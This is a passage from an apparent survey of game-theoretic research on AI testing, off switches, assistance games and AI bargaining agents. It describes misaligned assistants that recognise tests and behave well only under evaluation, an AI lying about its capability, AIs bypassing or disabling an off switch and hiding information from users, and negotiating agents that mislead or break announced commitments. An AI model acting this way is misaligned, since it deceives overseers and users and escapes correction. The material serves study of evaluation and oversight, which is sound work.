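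*AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) examines the second assumption with a simple model of a coding assistant. A company believes there is a 50% chance that its assistant is misaligned, meaning it would prefer to write code with security holes once it is in use. An aligned assistant always writes secure code. The company runs 1,000 tests and releases the assistant only if it finds no insecure code. If the assistant is released, users give it 10,000 tasks.

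A naive argument for safety assumes that the misaligned assistant writes insecure code on, say, 1% of tasks, whether or not they are tests. Its chance of passing 1,000 tests is then 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000. Since an aligned assistant always passes, passing all 1,000 reduces the odds of misalignment from even to about 1 to 23,000.

The argument fails if the assistant chooses its behaviour and can tell tests from real use. A misaligned assistant would then pass every test, just as an aligned one does, so the probability of misalignment would stay at 50% however many tests were run. Kovařík and colleagues compare this to the Volkswagen scandal, in which cars detected emissions tests and ran more cleanly during them. Like the cars, an AI system would not need real desires or understanding for the argument to apply.

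Now suppose that the assistant cannot tell tests from real use and does not remember earlier tasks. It has to write insecure code with the same probability p on every task. Suppose also that each insecure program is worth 1 to it once it is in use, while secure work and not being released are both worth 0. It passes with probability (1 − p)^1000 and then writes 10,000p insecure programs on average, so it wants to maximise

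(1 − p)^1000 × 10,000p.

A higher p is worth more after release but makes release less likely. The best balance is p = 1/1,001. The assistant then passes about 37% of the time and, if released, writes insecure code in about 10 of 10,000 tasks.

The next table compares the three versions. The last two columns follow from Bayes' rule and the model's numbers.

| Misaligned assistant | Chance it passes | Chance of misalignment after a pass | Average number of insecure programs after a pass |
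|---|---|---|---|
| Fails 1% of the time everywhere | 1 in 23,000 | about 1 in 23,000 | 0.004 |
| Chooses its behaviour, cannot recognise tests | 37% | 27% | 2.7 |
| Chooses its behaviour, always recognises tests | 100% | 50% | 5,000 |

Tests that the assistant cannot recognise are useful even though they often fail to catch it, because it has to behave well almost all the time to have a reasonable chance of release. More tests would make it more careful but would not catch it more often. With 10,000 tests, it would write insecure code about once in 10,000 tasks and still pass them all 37% of the time.

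The 37% figure depends heavily on the assistant's preferences. If it valued each secure program at more than about a thousandth of an insecure one, it would do best to write no insecure code, because it would lose too much if caught. If it disliked secure work so much that it would rather not be released than do mostly secure work, it would write insecure code often, and the tests would almost certainly catch it.

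The model also assumes that the company recognises every piece of insecure code in the tests and never withdraws the assistant after release. If testers overlook some kinds of harm, the tests don't limit those harms. Monitoring after release would help, especially in the last row of the table, where it would soon expose the assistant.

Real systems probably fall between always recognising tests and never recognising them. Kovařík and colleagues show that in this case, whether more tests help depends on which is easier to recognise, tests or real use. If real use is easy enough to recognise, adding tests may not raise the chance of catching a misaligned system. Making tests and real use look alike may then be a better use of effort.

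By mid-2025, Kovařík and colleagues could cite publicly available models that had correctly recognised they were being tested, and in one case had worked out the test's purpose. Models' scores on benchmarks for this kind of awareness were well above zero but not impressive, and the researchers expected them to rise. Models have become much more capable since then. A developer that relies on the second row of the table therefore needs evidence that its system cannot recognise the developer's tests.

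### When the players disagree about the game

In the testing model, the assistant knows how many tests the company runs. Suppose instead that the company runs 1,000 tests and the assistant has the number wrong. If it believes there are only 10, it writes insecure code on one task in 11, and the tests will almost certainly catch it. If it believes there are 100,000, it writes insecure code on about one task in 100,000, so it passes all the tests 99% of the time but does very little harm.

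*Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs* (Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward, 2025) studies a deeper disagreement, in which an AI misunderstands what a test is for. The AI's capability is high with probability 0.1 and low with probability 0.9. It reports high or low capability, and a person then decides whether to deploy it. The AI gets 1 if she deploys it and −1 otherwise.

The person is testing whether the AI is honest. She can see the AI's true capability, and she gets 1 for deploying an honest AI, −5 for deploying a dishonest one and 0 for deploying nothing. If both understood this, the AI would report truthfully, she would deploy it, and each would get 1.

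But the AI believes she is testing for dangerous capabilities. It thinks she cannot see its capability, and that she gets 1 for deploying an AI with low capability and −5 for deploying one with high capability. It also thinks all this is common knowledge. In the game it imagines, its best strategy is to report low capability every time. She would learn nothing from the report, but deploying the AI would still earn her 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.4 on average, so she would deploy it.

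When the AI's capability is low, its report is true and does no harm. When its capability is high, the AI lies, and the person sees the lie and does not deploy the AI. The AI then gets −1 and she gets 0, whereas both would have got 1 if she had explained the test. A tester may therefore want an AI to understand what the testers are looking for but be unsure whether it is in a test.

Harsanyi's method cannot represent this situation, because it requires both players to start with the same probabilities. The AI is certain that the test is about capability. If both players had started with the same nonzero probability that it was about honesty, the AI would still think that possible, since it has seen nothing to rule it out.

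Foxabbott and colleagues show that Nash equilibria still exist in such games but can make little sense. A complete strategy for the person must include what she would do in the game that the AI imagines. She is certain they are not playing that game, so any behaviour in it is a best response, even tossing a coin. So in one equilibrium, the AI expects her to toss a coin, even though it believes she is rational and sees the game as it does.

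Foxabbott and colleagues instead use a limited number of levels of belief and work upwards. At the lowest level, they fix how the other player behaves and find the best response. They then find the best response to that, and continue until they reach the real players. In the example, the AI expects a rational person in its imagined game to deploy it if it reports low capability, so it always reports low capability. The real person knows what the AI believes, so she can predict this and deploys the AI only when its capability really is low.

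## The off switch: the human and the AI each know something the other does not

Alice and Bobble had conflicting interests, as did the misaligned coding assistant and the company testing it. In a common-payoff game, all players receive the same payoff, so no player has a motive to mislead or exploit another. But an AI in such a game can still have a good reason to act without the human's permission.

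### An AI that is unsure what the human wants

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when an AI would let a person switch it off. An AI that is considering an action has three options: it can act at once, bypassing its off switch; switch itself off, which is worth 0; or propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the AI off. The AI wants whatever the human wants but is unsure what that is, while the human knows.

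Suppose the AI thinks the action is worth 10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 2 on average. If the AI waits for her decision, she allows the action only when it is good, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that waiting is never worse if the human always chooses correctly, and that it is strictly better whenever the action could be either good or bad. The AI loses nothing when she switches it off, because she does so only when the action would have done harm.

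But people make mistakes. If she gives the wrong answer with probability e, waiting is worth 6 − 10e, which is better than acting as long as e is below 0.4. An AI that is 95% sure the action is good expects 9 from acting and 9.5 − 10e from waiting, so it waits only if she is wrong less than 5% of the time. In this example, the AI waits when she is less likely to be wrong than it is. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the general condition similarly, as a comparison between the AI's confidence in its own choice and its confidence in hers. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say, for example, that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch.

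The human in this game knows everything the AI knows. In practice, an AI may have read files or sensor data that she has never seen.

### The File Deletion game

In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024), each player sees only part of the situation. In the paper's main example, a person wants an AI to delete some files. She knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, but the AI does not. Another AI agent has written code to do this. The AI can tell whether it is legacy code, which works only on version 1.0, or modern code, which works only on version 2.0, but she cannot. The four combinations of operating system and code are equally likely.

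The AI can run the code, drop it, or ask her whether to run it. Dropping it is worth 0 to both of them, and the table shows what running it is worth.

| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

Modern code crashes the older system, while legacy code on the newer one just fails to delete the files.

If the AI always asks, she learns nothing about the code from its question. On version 1.0, running the code is worth (3 − 5)/2 = −1 on average, so she says no. On version 2.0, it is worth (−1 + 5)/2 = 2, so she says yes. Over the four combinations, the payoff averages (0 + 0 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.

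Her answers are right for modern code and wrong for legacy code. She refuses legacy code on version 1.0, where it would work, and allows it on version 2.0, where it fails. The AI therefore does better by running legacy code without asking and asking only about modern code. The payoff then averages (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 7/4, and no other pair of strategies does as well. So the AI bypasses the human half the time, even though it wants exactly what she wants and she makes the best use of what she knows.

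They could do better still by talking. If the AI told her which code it had and asked every time, she would always answer correctly, and the payoff would be (3 + 5)/4 = 2. They would also get 2 if she told the AI her version number and it never asked.

Garber and colleagues prove a general result behind this. If one player knows everything relevant that the other knows, that player can make the decision without any loss to either, even if neither knows the full situation. An AI can therefore always defer to a human who knows everything it knows, as in the original game, and never needs to defer to a human who knows nothing beyond what it knows. The same holds if one player can tell the other everything relevant.

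### More information, less asking

Garber and colleagues show that the AI can ask less often if the human knows more or if the AI knows less, although the earlier results might suggest the opposite. Another version of the game has three operating systems and two types of code, and all six combinations are equally likely.

| | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | 3 |
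| Version 2.0 | 3 | 3 |

Suppose the human sees only the first digit of the version number. If that digit is 1, running the code is worth −3/4 on average, so she says yes only on version 2.0. The AI then does best by asking every time, and the payoff is (3 + 3)/6 = 1.

If she sees the full number, she also says yes on version 1.1, which is right for code B but wrong for code A. Across the three versions, asking about code A now gives a total of −2 + 3 = 1, while running it without asking gives 1 − 2 + 3 = 2. The AI therefore stops asking about code A, and the payoff rises to (2 + 3 + 3)/6 = 4/3. If it had kept asking every time, the payoff would have been 7/6.

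In the example where the AI knows less, it fixes bugs for a programmer who is equally likely to be a novice or an expert, and only she knows which she is. Her code is equally likely to have few, some or many bugs, and the AI sees which is the case. Its repairs sometimes introduce new bugs.

| | Few bugs | Some bugs | Many bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Expert | −4 | −1 | 2 |

The AI does best to go ahead if there are many bugs and ask otherwise, since a novice will then say yes and an expert no. This gets every case right, for a payoff of 11/6. If the AI cannot tell "some" bugs from "many", it has to treat both cases the same way. Going ahead loses 1 when the human is an expert and there are some bugs, which is less than the 2 it would miss out on by asking an expert when there are many. The AI therefore asks only when there are few bugs, and the payoff falls to 5/3.

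In both examples, the shared payoff is higher when the players know more. More information never lowers the payoff of a team that plays as well as possible. But it can let the players separate good cases from bad ones in new ways, and the best of these may require the AI to ask the human more often or less often.

Letting the AI tell the human a little of what it knows can also make it ask the human less often. In the next game, the AI sees the column and the human sees the row, and all twelve cases are equally likely.

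| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 10 | −20 | −2 |
| Row 2 | −20 | 10 | −2 |
| Row 3 | −20 | −20 | 3 |
| Row 4 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

If the AI can ask but cannot label its question, it asks every time. She says yes only in row 4, and the payoff is 60/12 = 5. If the AI can attach one of two labels, it can label X and Y differently, so that she says yes to X in rows 1 and 4 and to Y in rows 2 and 4. Z then has no label of its own. If Z shares Y's label, she says yes to it in rows 2 and 4, for a total of 18. Acting on Z without asking gives −2 − 2 + 3 + 20 = 19, so the AI stops asking about Z, and the payoff is 79/12, or about 6.6. With a third label, it could ask every time again and get about 6.9.

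This example corrects and rescales one from Garber and colleagues. In their version, sharing a label does exactly as well as not asking, so the example does not quite prove their point, but raising one payoff slightly fixes it. They also adjust the payoffs so that Z can be as common as they like, so one extra label can take the AI from always asking to almost never asking. The gain is tiny, however, since an AI that used its two labels and still asked every time would get 78/12, only about 1% less.

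A human may also fail to realise that the AI's question is informative. Garber and colleagues consider a human who answers as if the AI had asked at random. Extra information can then lower the payoff. Suppose an action is worth 1 in the first of three situations, whatever the AI sees. In the second, it is worth 2 if the AI sees A and −3 if it sees B. In the third, it is always worth −4. All six combinations are equally likely.

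If she can recognise only the third situation, she says yes in the other two. The AI asks when it sees A and switches itself off when it sees B, so the payoff is (1 + 2)/6 = 1/2. If she can tell all three apart, she says no in the second because the action is worth −1/2 there on average. She overlooks that the AI could choose to ask her only when it sees A. The payoff falls to 1/3, so an AI that wanted to help her would prefer her to know less.

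### When a helpful AI hides information

*Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) examines when an AI that fully shares a human's goals would restrict what she sees. An assistance game is a common-payoff game in which the AI has to find out what the human wants. Most work on these games is theoretical, but *The Oversight Game* (2025) describes a system called AssistanceZero that helped effectively in the video game Minecraft, where there were over 10^400 possible goals.

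An AI may hide some information to communicate what it knows. In one example, a user asks for a list of the available versions of CUDA, a package for running programs on graphics chips, and will install one of them. The AI knows which versions work with her other software but cannot tell her, so it removes the incompatible ones from the list. Each removal hides information, but if she knows the AI's rule, she learns more from the short list than she would from the full one. Even if she doesn't know the rule, she will pick a version that works.

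Emmons and colleagues prove that the AI never needs to hide anything in this way if it can freely tell the human all it knows, or if it knows nothing that she does not, provided she plays optimally. The AI may even do best to show her more. Suppose it installs CUDA on a machine that keeps no log by default, and the installation works half the time. Running an experiment is worth 1 if the installation worked and −2 if it did not. Without a log, she would not risk the experiment. The AI therefore turns logging on, so that she runs the experiment only when the installation worked, which raises the average payoff from 0 to 1/2.

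An AI may also hide things to learn what a user wants. Suppose she has to choose between two computers, both optimised for ordinary processors. She cares a lot about whether a computer is optimised for graphics chips and only a little about the brand of processor. The AI makes one look as if it were optimised for graphics chips, watches which one she picks, and uses what it learns to choose for her later. Emmons and colleagues avoid the word "deception", because a user who knew the AI's strategy could allow for it. But the trick works only if she believes what she is shown, and it is unnecessary if she can tell the AI her preferences.

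The remaining motive is to protect her from her own mistakes. Suppose one of two settings for a command is better, by either 1 or 7 with equal probability. The manual shows which setting is better and by how much, while a summary shows only which is better. Emmons and colleagues use a standard model in which people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. With the model's error parameter set to 1, she picks the better setting 73% of the time when the difference is 1, 98% when it is 4, and 99.9% when it is 7. With the manual she gets (0.73 × 1 + 0.999 × 7)/2, or about 3.86. With the summary she expects a difference of 4 and gets 0.98 × 4, or about 3.93. The gain is under 2% and depends entirely on this model of how people make mistakes.

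In a simulation, a human chose among five products, and the AI could hide products from her. The human and the AI could each see something about the products' value that the other could not. When the AI had no private information, every product it hid lowered the payoff. Hiding products became more beneficial as the AI's private information increased. When the human chose almost at random, the AI did best by hiding all but one product, in effect choosing for her.

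A user who finds out that an AI has hidden something from her cannot easily tell whether it did so for her benefit. Emmons and colleagues suggest that AI systems could disclose when they hide information and let users override this.

### When asking has a price

So far, asking has not reduced the payoff. If asking reduced it by 1 in the original game, the AI that was 60% sure would still ask a reliable human, since 6 − 1 is more than 2, but the AI that was 95% sure would act without asking, since 9.5 − 1 is less than 9.

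Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, shows how a penalty for asking can lead to an accident. A warehouse robot proposes to grab an item from a high shelf at speed. Its sensors show that a bracket is about to give way, which the operator cannot see from the floor. Only she knows how much she minds an accident. The grab is worth 430 to her if the shelf is sound and −840 if it is not. She thinks there is a 30% chance that it is unsound, so the grab seems worth 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49. The robot can only ask or go ahead, and asking carries a penalty of 100.

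If she treats the robot's question as routine, she will say yes. Asking would then waste 100, so the robot goes ahead without asking and the stack probably falls. But if both understand that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard, she will say no, and they lose 100 instead of 840. The robot should ask if it thinks there is more than a 12% chance (100/840) that she is the kind of operator who would want to stop it.

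A rule that the robot must always ask would not prevent this accident. Because the robot would ask every time, its question would no longer warn her, and she would say yes because the grab still seemed worth 49. The robot would need some other way to tell her about the bracket.

In repeated rounds, she can learn from accidents. A grab from an unsound shelf causes a fall or a dropped item 90% of the time, and a grab from a sound one never does, so a single accident proves there is a hazard. The robot can also ask when it expects her to say yes, to make her more careful next time. Tong shows that this can be worthwhile if future rounds matter enough.

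Further rounds can also weaken the AI's reason to leave its off switch alone. *The Veto Variable* (2026) points out that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had already noticed this. If the AI could learn from another source what the human wants, it might disable the switch, learn, and then decide.

Human error makes the AI's uncertainty more important. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that the AI never disables the switch when the human is fully rational, but when she makes errors, it leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain about what she wants. *The Veto Variable* cites work by Smitha Milli and others showing that an AI that acts on an imperfect person's underlying preferences can serve her better than one that follows her instructions literally.

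Finally, these games have no third player, such as an attacker. When an attacker could anticipate what the AI would tell a defender, the AI's help left the defender worse off. Mattsson and colleagues also give a zero-sum game in which the AI helps the defender by revealing part of what it knows, but not by revealing all of it.

### Should the AI always ask?

Garber and colleagues read their results in two ways. In the model, the AI acts without asking only when this serves the human, and making it ask every time in the File Deletion game would lower her payoff from 7/4 to 1. But a payoff function may leave out some of what she cares about, and an AI that maximises it without asking could then do harm she would have prevented.

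In the File Deletion game, the AI's goals can be wrong enough that the human does better if it always asks. Suppose that running legacy code on version 1.0 also deletes a folder she wants to keep, so running it is worth −3 to her, but the AI still counts it as 3. If the AI runs legacy code without asking, she gets (−3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 1/4 on average. If it always asks, she says no on version 1.0, as before, and gets 1 on average.

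Always asking is better for the human only if the true value in this case is below 0, which means the AI's figure must be too high by more than 3. But if the AI acts alone, her possible loss has no limit. If the true value were −100, she would get −24 on average, compared with 1 if the AI always asked.

An off switch protects her only from harm that she can foresee. If legacy code on version 2.0 were worth −4 instead of −1, running unknown code on that version would still be worth 1/2 on average, so she would say yes, and asking her would not help.

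It would be better for the AI to tell her which code it has and then ask. With the correct goals, this gives her a payoff of 2. In the folder example, she would allow only modern code on version 2.0 and get 5/4. Both payoffs are higher than she gets if the AI acts alone or asks without explaining. The choice between deference and payoff is therefore hardest when the AI knows something relevant that it cannot explain to her, perhaps because it is too long or too technical.

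*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) proposes giving an AI five separate goals in strict order of priority: waiting for permission, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing its task. Because the task comes last, the AI always waits, whatever it and the human each know. In the File Deletion game, it would get 2 if it could tell the human the type of code and 1 if it could not.

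Nayebi also allows for training that instils these goals imperfectly. In a single round, the chance that the AI acts without permission, lies or does something irreversible is at most proportional to the size of the errors. This is reassuring only if the errors are small and developers can measure them.

Deference does not guarantee that the AI is useful. Nayebi proves that an AI can accept correction and still do harm on average, or do good on average while resisting correction. If the human always switches the AI off when she expects harm, and switching it off is not itself harmful, an AI with his five goals does her no harm on average. This is a low standard, and an AI that runs legacy code without asking in the original File Deletion game also meets it.

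## Unequal AI agents bargaining for people

In the off-switch games, the AI and the human had the same goal. When two people each send an AI agent to haggle for them, the agents have opposing goals, at least on price. Both sides have private information, because only the seller knows the lowest price she would accept and only the buyer knows the most he would pay. One person may also have a better agent than the other.

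### Project Deal

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market the company ran for its employees' belongings in December 2025. AI agents did all the trading. Each of the 69 participating employees had $100 to spend. The company's AI model, Claude, interviewed each of them for under ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how they wanted their agent to negotiate. The agents then posted items, haggled and closed deals without checking with anyone.

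Anthropic ran four copies of the market at once. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each employee had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest. The real market was one of the all-Opus ones, and its agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. The employees did not know which market was real or how the markets differed until the end.

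Employees completed about two more deals with an Opus agent than with a Haiku agent. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less, or about 13% and 12% of the average price of $20.05. In one case, an Opus agent sold a broken folding bike for $65, while a Haiku agent sold it to the same buyer for $38.

The difference in the number of deals is the most reliable of these results, because the models were assigned at random. The price differences cover only items that sold. If Opus was better at finding keen buyers, part of the $2.68 came from search rather than haggling.

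Asking for a tough negotiator made no measurable difference. Sellers who asked for one got about $6 more per item, but they had also set asking prices about $26 higher. Buyers who asked for one paid no less than other buyers.

### Did anyone notice?

Afterwards, employees rated the fairness of individual deals from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other). Deals by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents 4.06. Anthropic concludes that people with weaker agents did not seem to notice their disadvantage.

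The survey gives this only limited support. Nobody had told the employees that some agents were weaker, so they had no reason to look for a difference. The average may also hide a difference. If the two ends of the scale stand for the buyer and the seller, a Haiku user's losses as a buyer and as a seller would pull the average in opposite directions.

In a more direct comparison, employees ranked what they had bought and sold in each market. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results. Chance could easily produce this split, but with only 28 people, the usual statistical test would detect a preference only if at least 20 favored the same model's results. If 61% of all users preferred their Opus results, the same share as in this sample, a survey of this size would miss that preference about five times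 in six.

People also care about what they get, and a few dollars may matter less to them than whether the agent bought something useful. For example, one agent bought its user a snowboard identical to the one he already owned.

### A benchmark for bargaining

Project Deal compares two agents with each other, but nobody knows what perfect play looks like in such a market. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) uses a simpler game with a computable equilibrium. A seller makes a product for $30 a unit, and a buyer resells it for $60. Demand averages either 80 or 40 units, with a standard deviation of 10. The buyer knows which average applies, while the seller considers the two equally likely. They take turns proposing a quantity and a total payment, for up to ten rounds, and get nothing if they never agree. Each round of delay multiplies a player's profit by that player's patience,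 a number between 0 and 1 that both sides know.

The benchmark is a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, which specifies the players' beliefs as well as their strategies. Each strategy must be a best response from every point in the game on, given the player's beliefs at that point. This rules out empty threats, such as a seller saying he will refuse an offer that he would gain by accepting. The beliefs must also follow from the strategies by Bayes' rule wherever it applies, so what the seller infers from a small order must be consistent with the buyer's strategy.

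Suppose the buyer makes the first offer. A unit earns $30 if she sells it and loses $30 if she does not, so the best order equals average demand. The joint profit is then about $2,161 with high demand and $961 with low demand. If both players have a patience of 0.9, the buyer can claim 52.6% of this profit, so a buyer with high demand earns about $1,137 by ordering 80 units. If she pretended to have low demand, she would get 40 units on the terms meant for a low-demand buyer. She would sell them all but earn only $745, so she has no reason to pretend.

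If the buyer's patience is only 0.4 and the seller's is still 0.9, the buyer's share falls to 15.6%. A high-demand buyer would then earn $338 by being honest and $389 by pretending to have low demand, so the seller could no longer trust an order for 40 units. A low-demand buyer therefore orders about 38. This lowers her profit by only about $4, because she might not have sold the last two units anyway. A high-demand buyer would have sold them, so she no longer gains by copying the smaller order.

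In the equilibria for this experiment, when the seller makes the first offer, a high-demand buyer accepts it and a low-demand buyer makes a counteroffer that the seller accepts. Across all conditions, agreement in the benchmark takes 1.25 rounds on average.

### Deals that lose money

Liang and Xu ran 9,840 negotiations with nine models, three each from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, with one from each of three capability tiers per company. In the main experiment, each model bargained with a copy of itself. The models agreed 98.9% of the time and achieved 95.4% of the possible joint profit, but they took 2.98 rounds on average.

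Buyers who made the first offer came close to the equilibrium, ordering about 78 units when demand was high and 42 when it was low. Sellers who went first proposed 60.5 units on average, about halfway between the two. That quantity suited neither type of buyer and led to more rounds of bargaining. With the patience levels set in the prompts, models lost about a third of the possible joint profit, mostly to delay. In practice, a round between AI agents takes seconds, so the delay may matter much less.

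The weaker models also accepted contracts that lost money for their own side, despite instructions not to. This happened in 19.2% of negotiations in the lowest tier, 0.6% in the middle tier and none in the top tier. Within the lowest tier, the rate was 36.2% for GPT-4o-mini and 20.0% for Qwen2.5-14B, but only 2.9% for Gemini-2.5-Flash. Gemini-2.5-Flash is the only one of the three that can reason before it answers, which probably explains much of the gap, although the other two are also older.

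Buyers made this mistake more often than sellers. A seller only has to compare the payment with the cost of production, while a buyer has to estimate how many units she will sell. An ordinary program could check both before an agent signs anything.

Each model faced its own copy, so these losses show that a weak agent can lose money for its user even against an equally weak opponent. They are not evidence of strong agents exploiting weak ones.

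### Equal rank, unequal shares

Liang and Xu also paired GPT-5.2 with the weaker GPT-5-mini, and the stronger model did better as both buyer and seller. GPT-5.2 got 52.3% of the joint profit when buying from GPT-5-mini, compared with 41.9% for GPT-5-mini when buying from a copy of itself. When GPT-5.2 was the seller, GPT-5-mini got only 35.2%, partly because GPT-5.2 held out longer.

The pattern was less simple between companies. The table shows the buyer's share when each of the three companies' top models bargained with the other two and with a copy of itself.

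| Seller | GPT-5.2 buys | Gemini-3-Pro buys | Qwen3-Max buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 38% | 54% | 59% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 43% | 54% | 61% |
| Qwen3-Max | 66% | 79% | 91% |

Qwen3-Max got the largest share as a buyer whichever model was selling, and kept the smallest share as a seller whichever model was buying. GPT-5.2 was the weakest buyer and one of the two best sellers. Liang and Xu describe Gemini-3-Pro as the strongest of the three against other companies' models, with an average share of 66.7% as a buyer. That average is raised by purchases from Qwen3-Max, the weakest seller, while Qwen3-Max's own average leaves out purchases from a copy of itself. Someone choosing an agent on these results would want a different model for buying than for selling.

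Liang and Xu conclude that the company behind a model predicts who gets the larger share better than the model's capability rank does. The table partly supports this, because all three models have the same rank but their shares differ widely. But the researchers never paired models of different rank from different companies, so they do not show whether a company's bargaining style can outweigh a gap in capability.

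In another test, Liang and Xu doubled the resale price to $120. GPT-4o-mini then earned more as a buyer than GPT-5.2 did, about $2,782 per negotiation compared with $2,059, even after counting failed and loss-making deals. They take this as evidence that a more capable buyer is not always better for its user. But each buyer again negotiated with a copy of itself, so GPT-4o-mini also faced a much weaker seller.

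These results are a problem for one proposed remedy for unequal agents. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) discusses credentials that would let people's agents deal only with agents of similar capability, as well as a basic level of service for everyone. Matching by capability would still have allowed a Qwen3-Max seller to bargain with a Gemini-3-Pro buyer, a pairing in which the seller kept only 21% of the profit.

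### Models that overlook their bargaining power

The patience levels in the prompts affected the split much more than the models' tier did. Buyers got 40% on average when the seller was much more patient, and 71% when the buyer was. The equilibrium shares are about 13% and 91%, so the models responded in the right direction but stayed closer to an even split. A user can choose the patience in her own agent's prompt, but in the experiment the other agent also knew this number, and a real opponent might not know or believe it.

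Some older models did not respond to bargaining power. In *LLM Rationalis?*, Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) had four small OpenAI models each negotiate the price of a house with a copy of itself. The seller would accept $225,000 or more, and the buyer would pay up to $235,000. The researchers gave one or both sides better or worse alternatives to a deal, and more or less time pressure. With full background information, GPT-4o-mini typically settled at $225,000 in all six versions. GPT-4.1-nano settled at $235,000 whether the buyer's position was strong or weak.

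People negotiating over the same house typically settled at $230,000. Shah and colleagues conclude that humans, unlike models, adapt to the situation. But the human negotiations came from an earlier dataset without these differences in power, so they show only that people split the difference when the two sides are roughly equal.

### Weak sellers and weak buyers

In some markets, a weak agent loses more by selling than by buying. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models trade real products, including cars, electronics and homes. Both sides knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost and only the buyer knew the budget. The average discount that GPT-3.5, the weakest model, got as a buyer varied by 14.9 percentage points depending on the seller. The average discount it gave as a seller varied by only 2.6 points depending on the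 buyer.

A comparison with a stronger model gave a similar result. With DeepSeek-R1 on both sides, the average discount was 6.1%. Replacing the seller with one of three weaker models raised the discount to between 11% and 17%, which cut the seller's takings by 7% to 14%. Replacing the buyer with a weaker model instead lowered it to between 3% and 5%, so the buyer paid only 1% to 2% more.

The retail price probably explains much of this difference. A buyer who starts with a 6.1% discount can lose only 6.1 points before she pays full price, while a seller can lose much more. In Project Deal, where people traded used goods without a common list price, a weak agent lost almost as much when buying as when selling.

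Some buyers' agents also revealed their private budget when the seller asked, although they had been instructed not to unless necessary. Sellers then aimed for that figure, and some buyers paid more than the retail price. Even when the budget stayed private, agents with larger budgets tended to accept the seller's price sooner. The average discount differed by almost 9 percentage points between the best and worst budget levels.

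### Knowing more and getting less

*Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) found that informed bargainers did worse than uninformed ones, the opposite of what theory predicts. Each of five models bargained with copies of itself over cheap goods such as rice and soap. The surplus from each trade was the difference between what the item was worth to the buyer and to the seller. In each round, both agents named a price, and they traded at the midpoint if the buyer's price was at least as high as the seller's.

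When only the seller knew both values, a Claude Sonnet 4.6 buyer got 70% of the surplus, and when only the buyer knew them, the seller got 68%. All five models showed the same pattern. Miceli-Barone and colleagues found that the uninformed agent asked for a lot and the informed one gave way. In Brams's version of Chicken, the driver who can predict the other also gives way, because swerving is his best response. The informed agent in these negotiations could have held out, so the result looks more like a flaw in how the models bargain.

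The informed agents also tried to mislead their opponents, but this did not earn them a larger share. Another model rated their honesty at between 1.0 and 1.3 on a scale from 0 to 4, where 1 means misleading but technically true.

Training can make an agent much better at exploiting others. Qwen3-8B, a small model, was trained to earn as much as possible against an untrained copy of itself. As a buyer, it pushed the price down by about 45% of the surplus, and as a seller it pushed the price up by 35% to 47%. Its honesty ratings fell in both roles. In one version, the trained seller's average price was higher than the item's value to the untrained buyer, so the buyer lost money. When both sides trained together, they closed fewer deals than before.

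Private information can also prevent deals that would benefit both sides. In a negotiation in *Who Should Know What?* (2026), an item cost a Claude Sonnet 5 seller 22.4 and was worth 26.6 to a GPT-5.1 buyer. The buyer's last offer was 26, which would have given the seller 3.6 of the 4.2 surplus. The seller rejected it, and both got nothing. Better agents could avoid some of these failures but not all. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that when each side's value is private, no voluntary bargaining procedure can in general guarantee every worthwhile trade.

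### Believing what other agents announce

In *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), groups of five agents played six games for ten rounds each. In every round, each agent made a private plan, announced an action to the others and then acted. The announcements were not binding.

In one game, five diners split a restaurant bill. Each expensive order lowers everyone's payoff by 1.2 and gives the diner who places it an extra 5. A diner therefore gains 3.8 by ordering the expensive meal, whatever the others do. If everyone orders it, each diner gets 2, compared with 3 if everyone orders the cheap meal.

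A Llama-4-Maverick agent dining with four copies of GPT-5.2 had an average payoff of 0.82, while the GPT agents averaged 2.37. With four copies of Claude Opus 4.6, Llama averaged 0.02 and the Claude agents averaged 2.62. These averages are consistent with Llama ordering the cheap meal about 31% of the time in the first group and 52% in the second, while the others always ordered the expensive one. Shi and colleagues attribute this to Llama's trust in the other agents. It tended to order the cheap meal when they said they would, but they did not keep their word.

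Llama did even worse when it announced last, after hearing everyone else. Its average fell to 0.23 with the GPT agents and −0.10 with the Claude agents. The extra information hurt it because it took the announcements at face value.

Llama's behaviour was a weakness only when it dined with other models. Five Llama agents dining together averaged 2.99 each, while five GPT agents averaged 2.00. The Llama agents broke their word in 98.4% of cases, but by announcing expensive meals and then ordering cheap ones. When Claude and GPT agents dined together, each got exactly 2.00, so neither exploited the other. The gaps were much smaller in the other five games.

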